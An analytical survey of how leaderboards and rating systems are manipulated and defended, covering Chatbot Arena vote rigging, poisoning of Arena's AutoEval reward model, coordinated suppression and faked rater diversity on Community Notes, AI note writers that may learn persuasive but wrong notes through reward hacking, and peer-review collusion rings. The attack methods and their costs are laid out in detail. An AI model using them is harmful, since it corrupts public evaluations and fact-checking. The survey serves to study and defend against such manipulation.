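
Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for free, whereas Bittensor's validators must stake money to have any influence. The site opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and is now called Arena. Its voters do not rate each other, but a developer's staff or supporters have an obvious reason to vote for that developer's models. The main obstacle is that voters see the models' names only after voting.

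Small advantages matter because the leading models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of 56 Elo points, or an average of about three points per place.

If a model is evenly matched with its opponents, and its supporters cast the votes in 5% of its battles and always choose it, its win rate rises from 50% to 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5%. This raises its rating by 400 × log10(52.5/47.5), or about 17 Elo points, which would move it up about six places near the top of that leaderboard.

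### Recognising anonymous models

Arena discards votes when a model gives its name in an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this does not keep models anonymous. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to pick out one target model by the words it used. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate with the most revealing prompts.

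In that test, half of the answers came from the target, but in a simulation of the whole site, the target appeared in only about 1.5% of battles. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the other battles would therefore raise more than three false alarms for every correct identification. Votes cast on false alarms don't favour any one model, so they waste the attackers' effort but don't undo the attack.

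Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, attempted the harder task of identifying every model. With 25 candidates, their classifier was right about 79% of the time. On the real site, it correctly identified 328 of 360 answers from three models. This was the only live part of either study, as both teams simulated their false votes to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard.

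Developers can recognise their own models more easily than outsiders can. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that developers know the training data and could build in a hidden signal. Such a signal would be similar to the secret word in the EigenBench experiment.

### How many false votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks. The simulated attackers voted only when they thought they had recognised the target, which they were assumed to do with 95% accuracy. The table shows four of the results.

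| Simulated change | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, from 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attackers had to enter about 65 battles to meet their target once. The vote counts in the table match the number of times the target would have appeared, so they seem to leave out votes cast on false alarms. At the assumed error rates, the attackers would have cast roughly four times as many votes as it shows.

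Min and colleagues also started from about 1.7 million votes, but some of their attackers voted in every battle, even those without the target model. When these attackers knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised six small models by about ten places on average. Attackers who rigged only the target's battles gained about four places from the same number of battles. These gains look large next to those in the table partly because the targets ranked well below the top. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that such models needed only about 30% as many false votes to move as higher-ranked ones.

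Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a classifier that made mistakes. Voting in every battle raised the target model about five places on average when attackers had the full voting record, and about three when they had only the published scores. Arena releases part of its voting data, so a real attacker's gain would fall between the two.

### Votes in battles without the target

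Because Bradley-Terry chains comparisons together, a false vote can help a model that was not in the battle.

Suppose each pair of models among A, B and C has met 100 times. B beat A 52–48, and both beat C 60–40. The fit puts B 9 points ahead of A. Someone then adds ten false votes for C over B. A's record has not changed and B still leads their direct meetings, but the new fit puts A 4 points ahead of B.

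Min and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the target never appeared in any of the attackers' battles. Attackers who rigged every battle they voted in still raised its rank by five or six places, while those who rigged only the target's own battles did not raise it at all.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. Bradley-Terry in effect ranks models the same way. Under a Borda count, voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival below candidates they like less. Kiribati uses the rule in some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting there.

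Fleisig and colleagues moved models up by as many as 20 places by adding up to 10,000 tactical votes to a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a gain of two or three places there might take about 100,000 tactical votes. The code and search leaderboards, with about 100,000 votes each, are much easier to manipulate.

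Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' ranks without false votes by adding battles in a language that suited the target model. Extra battles in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Tests for dishonest voting cannot detect this, because the votes reflect real preferences and only the choice of prompts is biased. Giving each language a fixed weight would help, but attackers could choose another kind of prompt. When the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language, models still gained up to 14 places.

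### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can decide a close race even if nobody cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025). On Chatbot Arena data, removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or about 0.003%, put a different model first. They confirmed this by refitting the ranking without those two votes.

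The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so a cheat would have needed very few votes to swap them. It is not evidence of manipulation, since the two votes may have been honest. The search picks out the most influential votes with hindsight, and removing two at random would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

Rankings from MT-bench were harder to overturn. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the test uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators. Rankings based on judge models instead of people were not consistently easier or harder to overturn.

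### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also enter several near-identical models, each of which collects its own random sample of votes, and advertise whichever does best. This is a version of a Sybil attack that uses duplicate candidates, although the copies do not endorse each other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the real site. Two identical entries scored 1069 and 1054 and ranked several places apart. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but according to Hays and colleagues, Arena did not allow ties in its ranking, so the copy that scored higher by chance still ranked higher.

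If 20 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, there are 24 models and its chance rises to 5/24, or 21%. Hays and colleagues prove that entering an extra copy helps a developer if the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about, provided there are enough models and votes. Copying a hopeless model or a certain winner achieves little. A developer may care only about leading among models whose weights anyone can download, rather than on the main leaderboard.

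Hays and colleagues then treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven places or more when one extra copy was added. Gains were larger on leaderboards with at most 30 votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding. Every simulated voter followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the gains from copying came from random variation alone.

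Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. No model's final score can then exceed that of any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of the same model, and they score 1510 and 1490. If the developer ranked the higher-scoring copy first, both scores stand and its best is 1510. Otherwise that copy's score is lowered to 1490, which becomes the developer's best. The developer cannot tell in advance which copy will score higher, so its best score averages 1500, the same as for a single entry. Without the rule, its best score would be 1510 either way.

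The protection is approximate and improves as votes accumulate. A developer might also rank its models dishonestly. If it mainly wanted to win among open-weight models, it could rank its open model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model could not lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues propose applying the rule separately within each leaderboard to remove this motive. In another version, the developer's order counts only where the votes are too close to separate the models.

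The rule also depends on knowing which models belong to the same developer. If a company entered copies through an apparently independent firm, they would not count toward the company's cap. This would still take more effort than submitting another version under its own name.

Fleisig and colleagues found that adding copies of another developer's model can also raise a target model's rank, if the target usually beats that model and its rivals do not. Adding ten copies of the most favourable model raised some targets by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven were more typical. These figures may be too high, because the simulated copies repeated the original model's recorded results, including any lucky ones, whereas real copies would receive new votes.

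To limit such gains, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving less weight to wins by models with poor records. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81. The change resembles a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru, where tactical voting seems to be much less effective than in Kiribati.

### The dispute over private testing

Private testing gives developers another way to benefit from luck, without leaving extra entries on the leaderboard. Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one developer privately tested 27 variants, and argues that letting developers choose their best score biased the ranking in favour of a few companies. In an account quoted by Willison, a software developer, the researchers say they learned of the practice in November 2024,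 after asking why their own model, Aya Expanse, appeared in relatively few battles. The researchers therefore had an interest in the outcome, as Arena did in defending its ranking.

In its reply, Arena denied any special treatment. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Arena also rejected the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, saying that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of variation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

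A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a typical model's score is about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high on average. Luck alone would add 100 points only if each variant had about 60 votes.

But Arena was wrong to call the boost minimal. At three points per place, 11 points would lift a model nearly four places at launch, when it gets the most attention. If the variants differ in real quality, though, the higher score is partly deserved because, as Arena argues, choosing the best one produces a better model.

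For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to Arena's policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, any model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until it has "enough" new votes. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw them, but they cannot stop a test of a publicly available model once it has begun, and they must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. These rules make it harder to hide a bad public result or enter throwaway copies.

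### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

(accounts × price per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier.

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and extra votes cost almost nothing, so the attack costs about $440 in total, which is the cost of the classifier. Login requirements make each account more expensive, and rate limits mean the attacker needs more of them. If each account could enter only 100 battles, moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first in the simulation would have taken 450 accounts.

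Arena could also refuse to count votes on repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that attackers would then pay about $2.20 for each new prompt, because they would have to train the classifier on it first. The Gemini attack would cost about $1,500 if the rule applied only to prompts with votes, and $99,000 if it applied to every battle entered. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had never seen, and attackers would avoid most of this expense by using one like it.

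Anomaly tests look for users whose votes differ from normal behaviour. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, one such test caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Arena could publish slightly altered scores so that voters who followed them would stand out. In the simulations, larger alterations made these attackers easier to detect but made the public ranking less accurate.

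Min and colleagues found that attackers could lower the detection rate to 20% by making about 20% of their votes honest, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tested a filter that discards any vote against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time. The attackers who voted in every battle still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter.

Such a filter also distorts honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards the other 25% of the votes and makes the stronger model appear to win every time. An attacker who had already given a model a false lead of that size would also benefit, because the filter would discard the votes against that model.

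By early 2025, Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding login and further checks against bots. The April 2026 policy mentions none of these measures. In the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Some of the paper's authors had helped to build the platform, so they knew its defences well but had a stake in its reputation. Arena's statement is only weak evidence that nobody had cheated, since the simulated attackers could avoid detection by mixing in ordinary votes.

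### AutoEval: a ranking model trained on past votes

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to score new models before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that voters would prefer the new one. These probabilities count as fractional votes, and Arena combines them with human votes on other models to calculate the new model's score. The whole process takes less than an hour. The score carries an "AutoEval" label until enough human votes arrive to check it.

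To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at above 0.98. In pairwise comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Adjacent models near the top are often much closer than that, so AutoEval is better at placing a model in the right part of the table than at determining which model comes first.

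Supporters cannot raise a new model's first score by voting for it, because that score uses no human votes on the model. Earlier false votes could still affect the score by acting as poisoned preference labels in the reward model's training data. Biased prompts could also affect it. If someone had flooded the site with questions in Hungarian, AutoEval might sample those questions and favour models that answer them well. Fleisig and colleagues warn of this risk for any later evaluation that reuses an arena's prompts.

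Developers could also train their models to please the reward model, as Dietz warned they would with judge models. If they had no access to the reward model, they could build an imitation from the votes that Arena publishes. Arena's test used models released before or shortly after AutoEval's launch. Their developers had little time to adapt to AutoEval, so the high correlation may not last.

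## Community Notes: requiring endorsement from people who usually disagree

Arena counts every vote equally, so like-minded supporters can raise a model's ranking by voting in large numbers. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is designed to limit the influence of such a group. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI accounts have also written notes since 2025, and by May 2026 they were writing about half of the notes shown to the public.

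Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta now uses the same basic scoring method and that TikTok and Google have similar systems.

### The scoring model

At first, Birdwatch selected notes if at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful". But people mostly rate notes that they come across while using the site, and followers of a post's author are more likely than others to rate notes on that post. A note's approval rate therefore depends heavily on who happened to see it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, replaced the 84% rule with a model that predicts each rating:

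predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. Both are positions on a single scale, which the model estimates from the ratings alone. In practice the scale mostly corresponds to political orientation. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive, which raises the predicted rating regardless of the note's quality.

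The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each term. The penalty is five times heavier for quality than for viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever possible.

Suppose two notes each receive 20 ratings, 18 of them "helpful". Each rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1, and μ and each rater's leniency are both fixed at 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use.

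| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from raters at −1 | 18 helpful | 9 helpful, 1 not |
| Ratings from raters at +1 | 2 not helpful | 9 helpful, 1 not |
| Approval | 90% | 90% |
| Fitted viewpoint | −0.50 | 0 |
| Fitted quality | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With the raters fixed, the calculation amounts to subtracting 0.34 from each rating for the average and leniency, then drawing a straight line through the results. Quality is the line's height at viewpoint zero. Note A's line falls from 0.66 at viewpoint −1 to −0.34 at +1, so its height at zero is 0.16, which the penalties reduce to 0.14. Note B's line is flat at 0.56, which the penalties reduce to 0.49.

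X shows a note if its quality reaches 0.40, so only note B appears. That threshold was the same in 2022 and in the 2026 paper, but X has added exceptions. Once a note is shown, it may have to fall below 0.39 before X removes it, and a note needs 0.50 if many raters complain of faults such as unreliable sources. A note's status locks after two weeks. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had "helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

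Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. Democrats and Republicans also found the model's notes more helpful, by about three and ten percentage points respectively. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which probably inflated the results for the one they chose. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%.

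### How raters earn influence

The system also scores the raters. It fits the model once, gives each note a provisional label, and checks how often each rater agreed with the labels. The 2022 version discarded raters who matched fewer than 66% of the labels, then fitted the model again. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters and ratings. New contributors also have to rate well before they can write notes. Social Media Today reported that they need a "Rating Impact" of at least 5, which they earn by rating notes before the outcome is known and matching that outcome.

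A rater could easily pass this test by waiting for the outcome and copying it. To prevent this, the 2022 version counted only the first five ratings of a note, and only those made within 48 hours, before X published any data about them. The Community Notes documentation describes a later rule that generally counts ratings made before a note first receives a status other than "needs more ratings".

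These rules stop raters from copying a result, but raters can still guess it. Someone with nine counted ratings can differ from the outcome three times, but a fourth disagreement takes them below 66%. If they see an error in a note that most people will like, it is safer to rate the note helpful or skip it. Since the label depends on agreement across viewpoints, the rule at least rewards guessing what both sides will accept rather than what one's own side wants. Schemes that pay raters for agreement create the same temptation.

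### One-sided voting

The model handles one-sided promotion well. If everyone who rates a note has a viewpoint of −1 and calls it helpful, the note's fitted quality is only about 0.11, whether there are twenty raters or twenty thousand. The model reduces the score less when the group is moderate. If all raters are at −0.3, the fitted quality is 0.41, just enough to pass. X now also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero, which stops a group whose viewpoints are all on one side.

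It is much easier for one side to suppress a note, because the system requires support from both sides and so gives each something close to a veto. If four more raters at +1 call note B unhelpful, its quality drops from 0.49 to 0.37 and it loses its place.

Some Telegram channels have tried to coordinate ratings of Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported on one, Shadow of Ezra, which had more than 160,000 subscribers. A note correcting the channel's X post about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later it had lost that status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal about the Kennedy note worked, but notes can also lose their status through ordinary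 ratings.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated suppression across the whole system. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Even without dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in most of their tests. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it failed to publish over 80%.

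They then added raters who voted down every helpful note they saw. Once these made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes. In another test, the dishonest raters attacked only notes with one political slant and rated everything else honestly. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every helpful note they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, dishonest raters making up as little as 5% of the total could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

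The test of raters' records failed at the same point, when dishonest raters exceeded about 12%. When they were rarer, their votes clashed with the provisional labels, and the system removed most of these raters. Above that level, they changed the labels enough to pass the test. The high threshold also helps dishonest raters. In the simplified model used for notes A and B, a note with evenly balanced raters needs about 80% approval to reach 0.40. If 90% of honest raters like a note but 12% of all raters always vote against it, its approval falls to 79%.

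In the simulation, dishonest raters were a random sample, so they came from both political sides, unlike the members of a typical partisan campaign. This makes little difference for suppression, since four hostile votes would lower note B to 0.36 if split between the two sides and to 0.37 if all from one side. The size of the attack matters more, because 12% of the 1.15 million people in X's data would be about 138,000 accounts. The simulation shows what it takes to disable the whole system, but most attackers would only want to suppress a few notes.

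### Building a false history of disagreement

To promote a note, colluders need to look like people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues, at Stanford University and X, showed how colluders could do this. The model estimates an account's viewpoint only from its past ratings, so an attacker can choose a viewpoint for each account and rate old notes to match. Once the estimated viewpoints are spread across the scale, the accounts all endorse the target note, and the model counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

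For each old note, an account gives the rating closest to what the model would predict for the account's chosen viewpoint. Suppose a note has a quality of 0.1 and a viewpoint of −0.8. For an account with a chosen viewpoint of −0.4, the predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.1 + 0.32 = 0.76, so it votes "helpful". For a partner with a chosen viewpoint of +0.4, the prediction is 0.12, so it votes "not helpful". X publishes ratings only after 48 hours, so attackers who want to rate new notes have to estimate each note's quality and viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to do this from the note's text alone.

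The researchers simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes and ended up with viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to lift recent notes above 0.40. The table shows the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Quality before the attack | Attackers between −0.4 and 0.4 | Attackers between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
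| Below 0.13 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Below 0.24 (the median) | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2 | 31.6 |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% requires more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts had reached. The 7.0% figure matches the viewpoints they did reach. With so few votes, the attack mostly works on notes that are already close to passing, and it failed on every note scoring below −0.05, the level at which X labels a note "not helpful".

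Selvam and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about $30.50 per note. That covers ten phone plans at $3 each, since every account needs a verified number, and ten votes at five cents each. It excludes the labour of building the false histories, which would add another $50 at 100 ratings per account. Accounts must also be at least six months old, so the attacker has to plan ahead, but the total cost is still small.

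A rater can also raise a note's quality score by voting "not helpful". Suppose the existing raters are all close to −0.5 and like the note. If someone at −1 then votes against it, the fitted line tilts upwards to the right, and its height at zero rises. The model in effect predicts that people further to the right would like the note even more, although none of them has rated it.

Colluders who behave like this are hard to catch by looking for mutual support, because their records show them on opposite sides. A group might not even need false histories, because the model has only one viewpoint scale. Investors in the same company who range from left to right would look like a diverse set of raters. Adding more scales might expose such a group, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the model could then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste in humour or writing style.

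### Defences against false diversity

Selvam and colleagues studied only the core model, to which X adds several checks. One detects accounts with unusually similar rating patterns and can discard their votes. Another recalculates each note's quality without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both are more useful against accounts that attack many notes than against a group that attacks once. Requiring four "helpful" ratings from each side hardly hinders the attackers, since they already have accounts on both sides.

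X therefore added a check that uses only ratings it has requested, through notifications or a feed of notes that need attention. If a note's estimated quality based on these ratings differs too much from the estimate based on all ratings, X does not show the note as helpful. Attackers can no longer rely on sending ten accounts straight to the target, because X might not ask any of them for a rating. If X asked a random 1% of raters, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the phone plans and target votes would cost about $3,050 instead of $30.50. That figure comes from the cost model, not from a test of the live system. The check can keep a doubtful note off the site, but it cannot bring back a good note that a campaign has voted down.

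### AI note writers

In 2025, X began letting developers build "AI Note Writers", programs that search for eligible posts and submit notes through X's developer interface. According to X's announcement, quoted in Social Media Today, these accounts must first earn the ability to propose notes, and people still decide which notes appear.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that AI accounts wrote an average of 11% of notes with "helpful" status in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. It found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. A public tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, recorded a peak AI share of 58.8% on 5 May. The tracker counts notes as AI-written only if they come from accounts enrolled through the developer interface. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment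 allows AI to write the first draft* describes "collaborative notes", which form a separate category, so AI's real contribution is larger. Part of the rise in AI's share may come from a decline in human activity. Indicator cites research that found fewer contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after the launch of X's chatbot, Grok.

Reports disagree about whether AI notes are better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, identified 24 active AI accounts. The institute's press release, *New R Street Study*, announced that AI writers outperform humans. According to Columbia Journalism Review, among notes that had received a verdict, raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, and quality varied widely between bots. Most notes never receive a verdict, so the answer may depend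 on whether one counts all notes or only those with a verdict. AI writers also choose which posts to correct, so one that picks easy cases will have a better record. A "helpful" verdict shows that a note won broad approval but does not establish that the note is accurate.

### Training AI writers on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes using the ratings to train the AI writers, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. Several of its authors work on Community Notes at X. A reward model would learn to predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected quality score, the i_n of the scoring model, and train the writer to raise it. Other developers train models on other kinds of user feedback, but this method aims to please people who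 disagree with each other.

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", which can happen even if every rater is honest. If people sometimes find inaccurate notes helpful, an AI writer trained on their ratings will learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. Scoring across viewpoints does not prevent this when both sides share a mistake, just as a varied panel of judge models can be unanimously wrong. The AI writer might also settle into a bland style that offends nobody. AI writers could also produce more notes than people have time to rate, so each note would depend on fewer votes and be easier to manipulate.

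Dishonest raters would add to these problems. If a campaign kept voting down accurate notes about one politician, the reward model would learn that such notes score badly. Li and colleagues also suggest that AI writers should choose posts partly by how likely a note is to succeed. A writer trained on the campaign's votes might stop correcting that politician's posts, leaving no suppressed notes to reveal the campaign. Colluders who faked a diversity of views would instead teach the writer that their favourite claims appeal to both sides. Removing the colluders' accounts later would not change a writer already trained on their votes.

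An attacker would need far more votes to skew the training data than to skew a single note, because ten false ratings make almost no difference among more than 120 million. But niche subjects have few raters, so a campaign there could make up a large share of the training data on that subject. Eight accounts write half of the visible notes, so a bias in one of them could also spread quickly.

Li and colleagues propose several safeguards, starting with leaving the rating to humans. X would verify that each account belongs to a different person, limit the influence of any one account, and look for coordinated voting. To help raters spot persuasive errors, one AI could attack a note's evidence while another defends it. Training could reward new approaches as well as high predicted scores, and a filter could group near-identical notes so that raters see only a few of them.

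The paper does not test these research proposals. Verifying identities would make the ten-account attack much harder for one person, but ten real people could still agree to vote against each other for months and then endorse the same note. The AI debate might help more against such a group, because it draws attention to a note's sources and claims rather than its supporters. But it only works if raters read the arguments, and colluders have already decided how to vote.

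## Conference reviewing: reviewers who accept each other's papers

Colluders on X can go straight to the note they want to rate, but at a computer science conference the organisers decide who reviews each paper, usually after asking reviewers for their preferences. Many reviewers are also competing to have their own papers accepted. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) began requiring at least one author of every submission to agree to review, according to the blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. Two authors who are assigned each other's papers can therefore trade favourable reviews.

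Reviewers read the titles and abstracts, then "bid" for the papers they would prefer to review. Software combines the bids with a measure of how closely each paper's text resembles the reviewer's past work. Under a formula based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used in 2016, a bid doubles the match score. The software then picks the assignment with the highest total score, typically with three reviewers per paper and at most six papers per reviewer.

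Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated one dishonest bidder among 2,435 reviewers. The bidder bid for a single target paper and marked every other paper as unwanted. For the reviewer whose work was the eighth-closest match to the target, bidding this way raised the chance of being assigned it from 0% to 100%. The hundredth-closest match had a better than one in four chance of getting the paper with the same strategy.

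### Reports of collusion rings

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, Littman, a computer scientist who had helped to organise several large conferences, described a collusion ring in artificial intelligence and machine learning. These conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so the members told each other the titles of their papers. They concealed their conflicts of interest and bid to review the papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote very positive reviews and in some cases privately lobbied senior organisers. Some members sent threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring. Others temporarily changed their names in the reviewing system, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

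Reviewers have a clear motive to collude, because these conferences accept only 15% to 25% of submissions and publications determine who gets academic jobs. Honest work also doesn't reliably get accepted. In 2014, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same tenth of its submissions, and each rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted.

The evidence for the ring is second-hand. Littman relays the conclusions of the conference's chairs, who spent a long time on their analysis, and says he has no reason to doubt them. But the chairs' evidence is not public, and Littman does not name the conference or say how large the ring was or how many papers it got accepted. He also mentions a possible ring in computer architecture and a possible link between it and the death of a junior researcher, but presents both as unconfirmed.

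Jecmen and colleagues quote another report, in which investigators found that committee members and authors in a community of the Association for Computing Machinery had colluded to bid for and promote each other's papers. Outsiders cannot check either case, but organisers have little reason to invent such embarrassing stories, so such rings have probably existed. How common they are is unknown.

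### Forbidding loops

Conferences can stop two authors from reviewing each other's papers, but three or more can still trade favours in a loop, where each reviews the next one's paper and the last reviews the first's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2022) studies how to assign papers to reviewers without creating any loop up to a chosen length.

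The study used 911 papers submitted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and drew reviewers from those papers' authors. In samples of 900 papers, the standard method assigned 32% of reviewers to a mutual pair, in which two people review each other's papers, and 55% to a loop of at most four people. Nobody had arranged these loops, so a mutual pair is weak evidence of a ring. But the standard method gives many honest reviewers an opportunity to start one.

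Finding a loop-free assignment is NP-hard even if only mutual pairs are banned, each paper has at most two authors, and nobody is qualified to review more than three papers. The problem is easier at real conferences because most papers have many possible reviewers. Boehmer and colleagues use a simple procedure that repeatedly adds the best available match that does not close a loop. If a paper is left without enough reviewers, the procedure takes a suitable reviewer from another paper and finds that paper a replacement. They prove that this works under certain conditions. For the 9,251 submissions to a large AI conference in 2022, it would always find an assignment without mutual pairs if no author had more than ten papers, no paper had more than ten authors, and nobody had a conflict of interest with more than 700 papers.

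Banning review loops reduces reviewer fit only slightly. On average, the best assignment without mutual pairs had a total match score at most 0.8% below the unrestricted one. The faster procedure scored about 3% lower, whether the ban covered loops of two, three or four people. Recruiting more authors as reviewers is no substitute for a ban. It increased the share of papers in loops, because more papers then had an author among the reviewers.

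A loop ban only stops reviewers from returning favours at the same conference. As Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge, A can review B's paper this year and have B return the favour at another conference. The ban also doesn't stop a reviewer from bidding for a rival's paper to reject it.

### Capping the chance of each pairing

Jecmen and colleagues address one-way favours and hostile reviews by making the assignment partly random. The organisers set a cap, q, on the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The software calculates the probabilities that give the highest expected match score under the cap, then draws an assignment with those probabilities. With q = 0.5, a cheat gets the target paper at most half the time, whatever the bids.

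If two colluders each want to review the other's paper, and each has an independent chance of at most 50% of being assigned it, both succeed at most 25% of the time. At least one still succeeds up to 75% of the time, so the cap prevents exchanges better than it prevents favours in general. The 25% limit may not hold, because the method controls each pairing separately and doesn't guarantee independent draws. If the two draws always came out the same way, both colluders would succeed up to half the time.

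A cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the highest possible match score on the ICLR data. This 9.2% loss is much larger than the loss from banning loops, although the two studies used different numbers of reviewers. Neither figure directly measures how much worse the reviews would be, since the match score is only a proxy for expertise.

A large ring can defeat the cap by having many members bid for the same paper. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers, and the ring's bids make six of its members the best matches. At q = 0.5, the software gives each of them a 50% chance of being assigned. Those chances add up to three reviewers, so the ring fills all three places every time, though it needs six members to do so instead of the three it would need without the cap.

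To prevent this, organisers can sort reviewers into groups, for example by institution, and never give a paper to two members of the same group. In a test with random groups of 15, this caused no further loss of match score. With three groups of 811 reviewers each, the loss was only 0.9%. But ring members who come from different institutions and hide their ties would be spread across the groups, so they could still be given the same paper.

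### Rules that make self-promotion useless

Reviewers can improve their own papers' chances without a partner by marking down competing papers. Deleting self-endorsements from the matrix does not stop this. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, looked for selection rules under which participants' votes do not affect their own chances of being selected.

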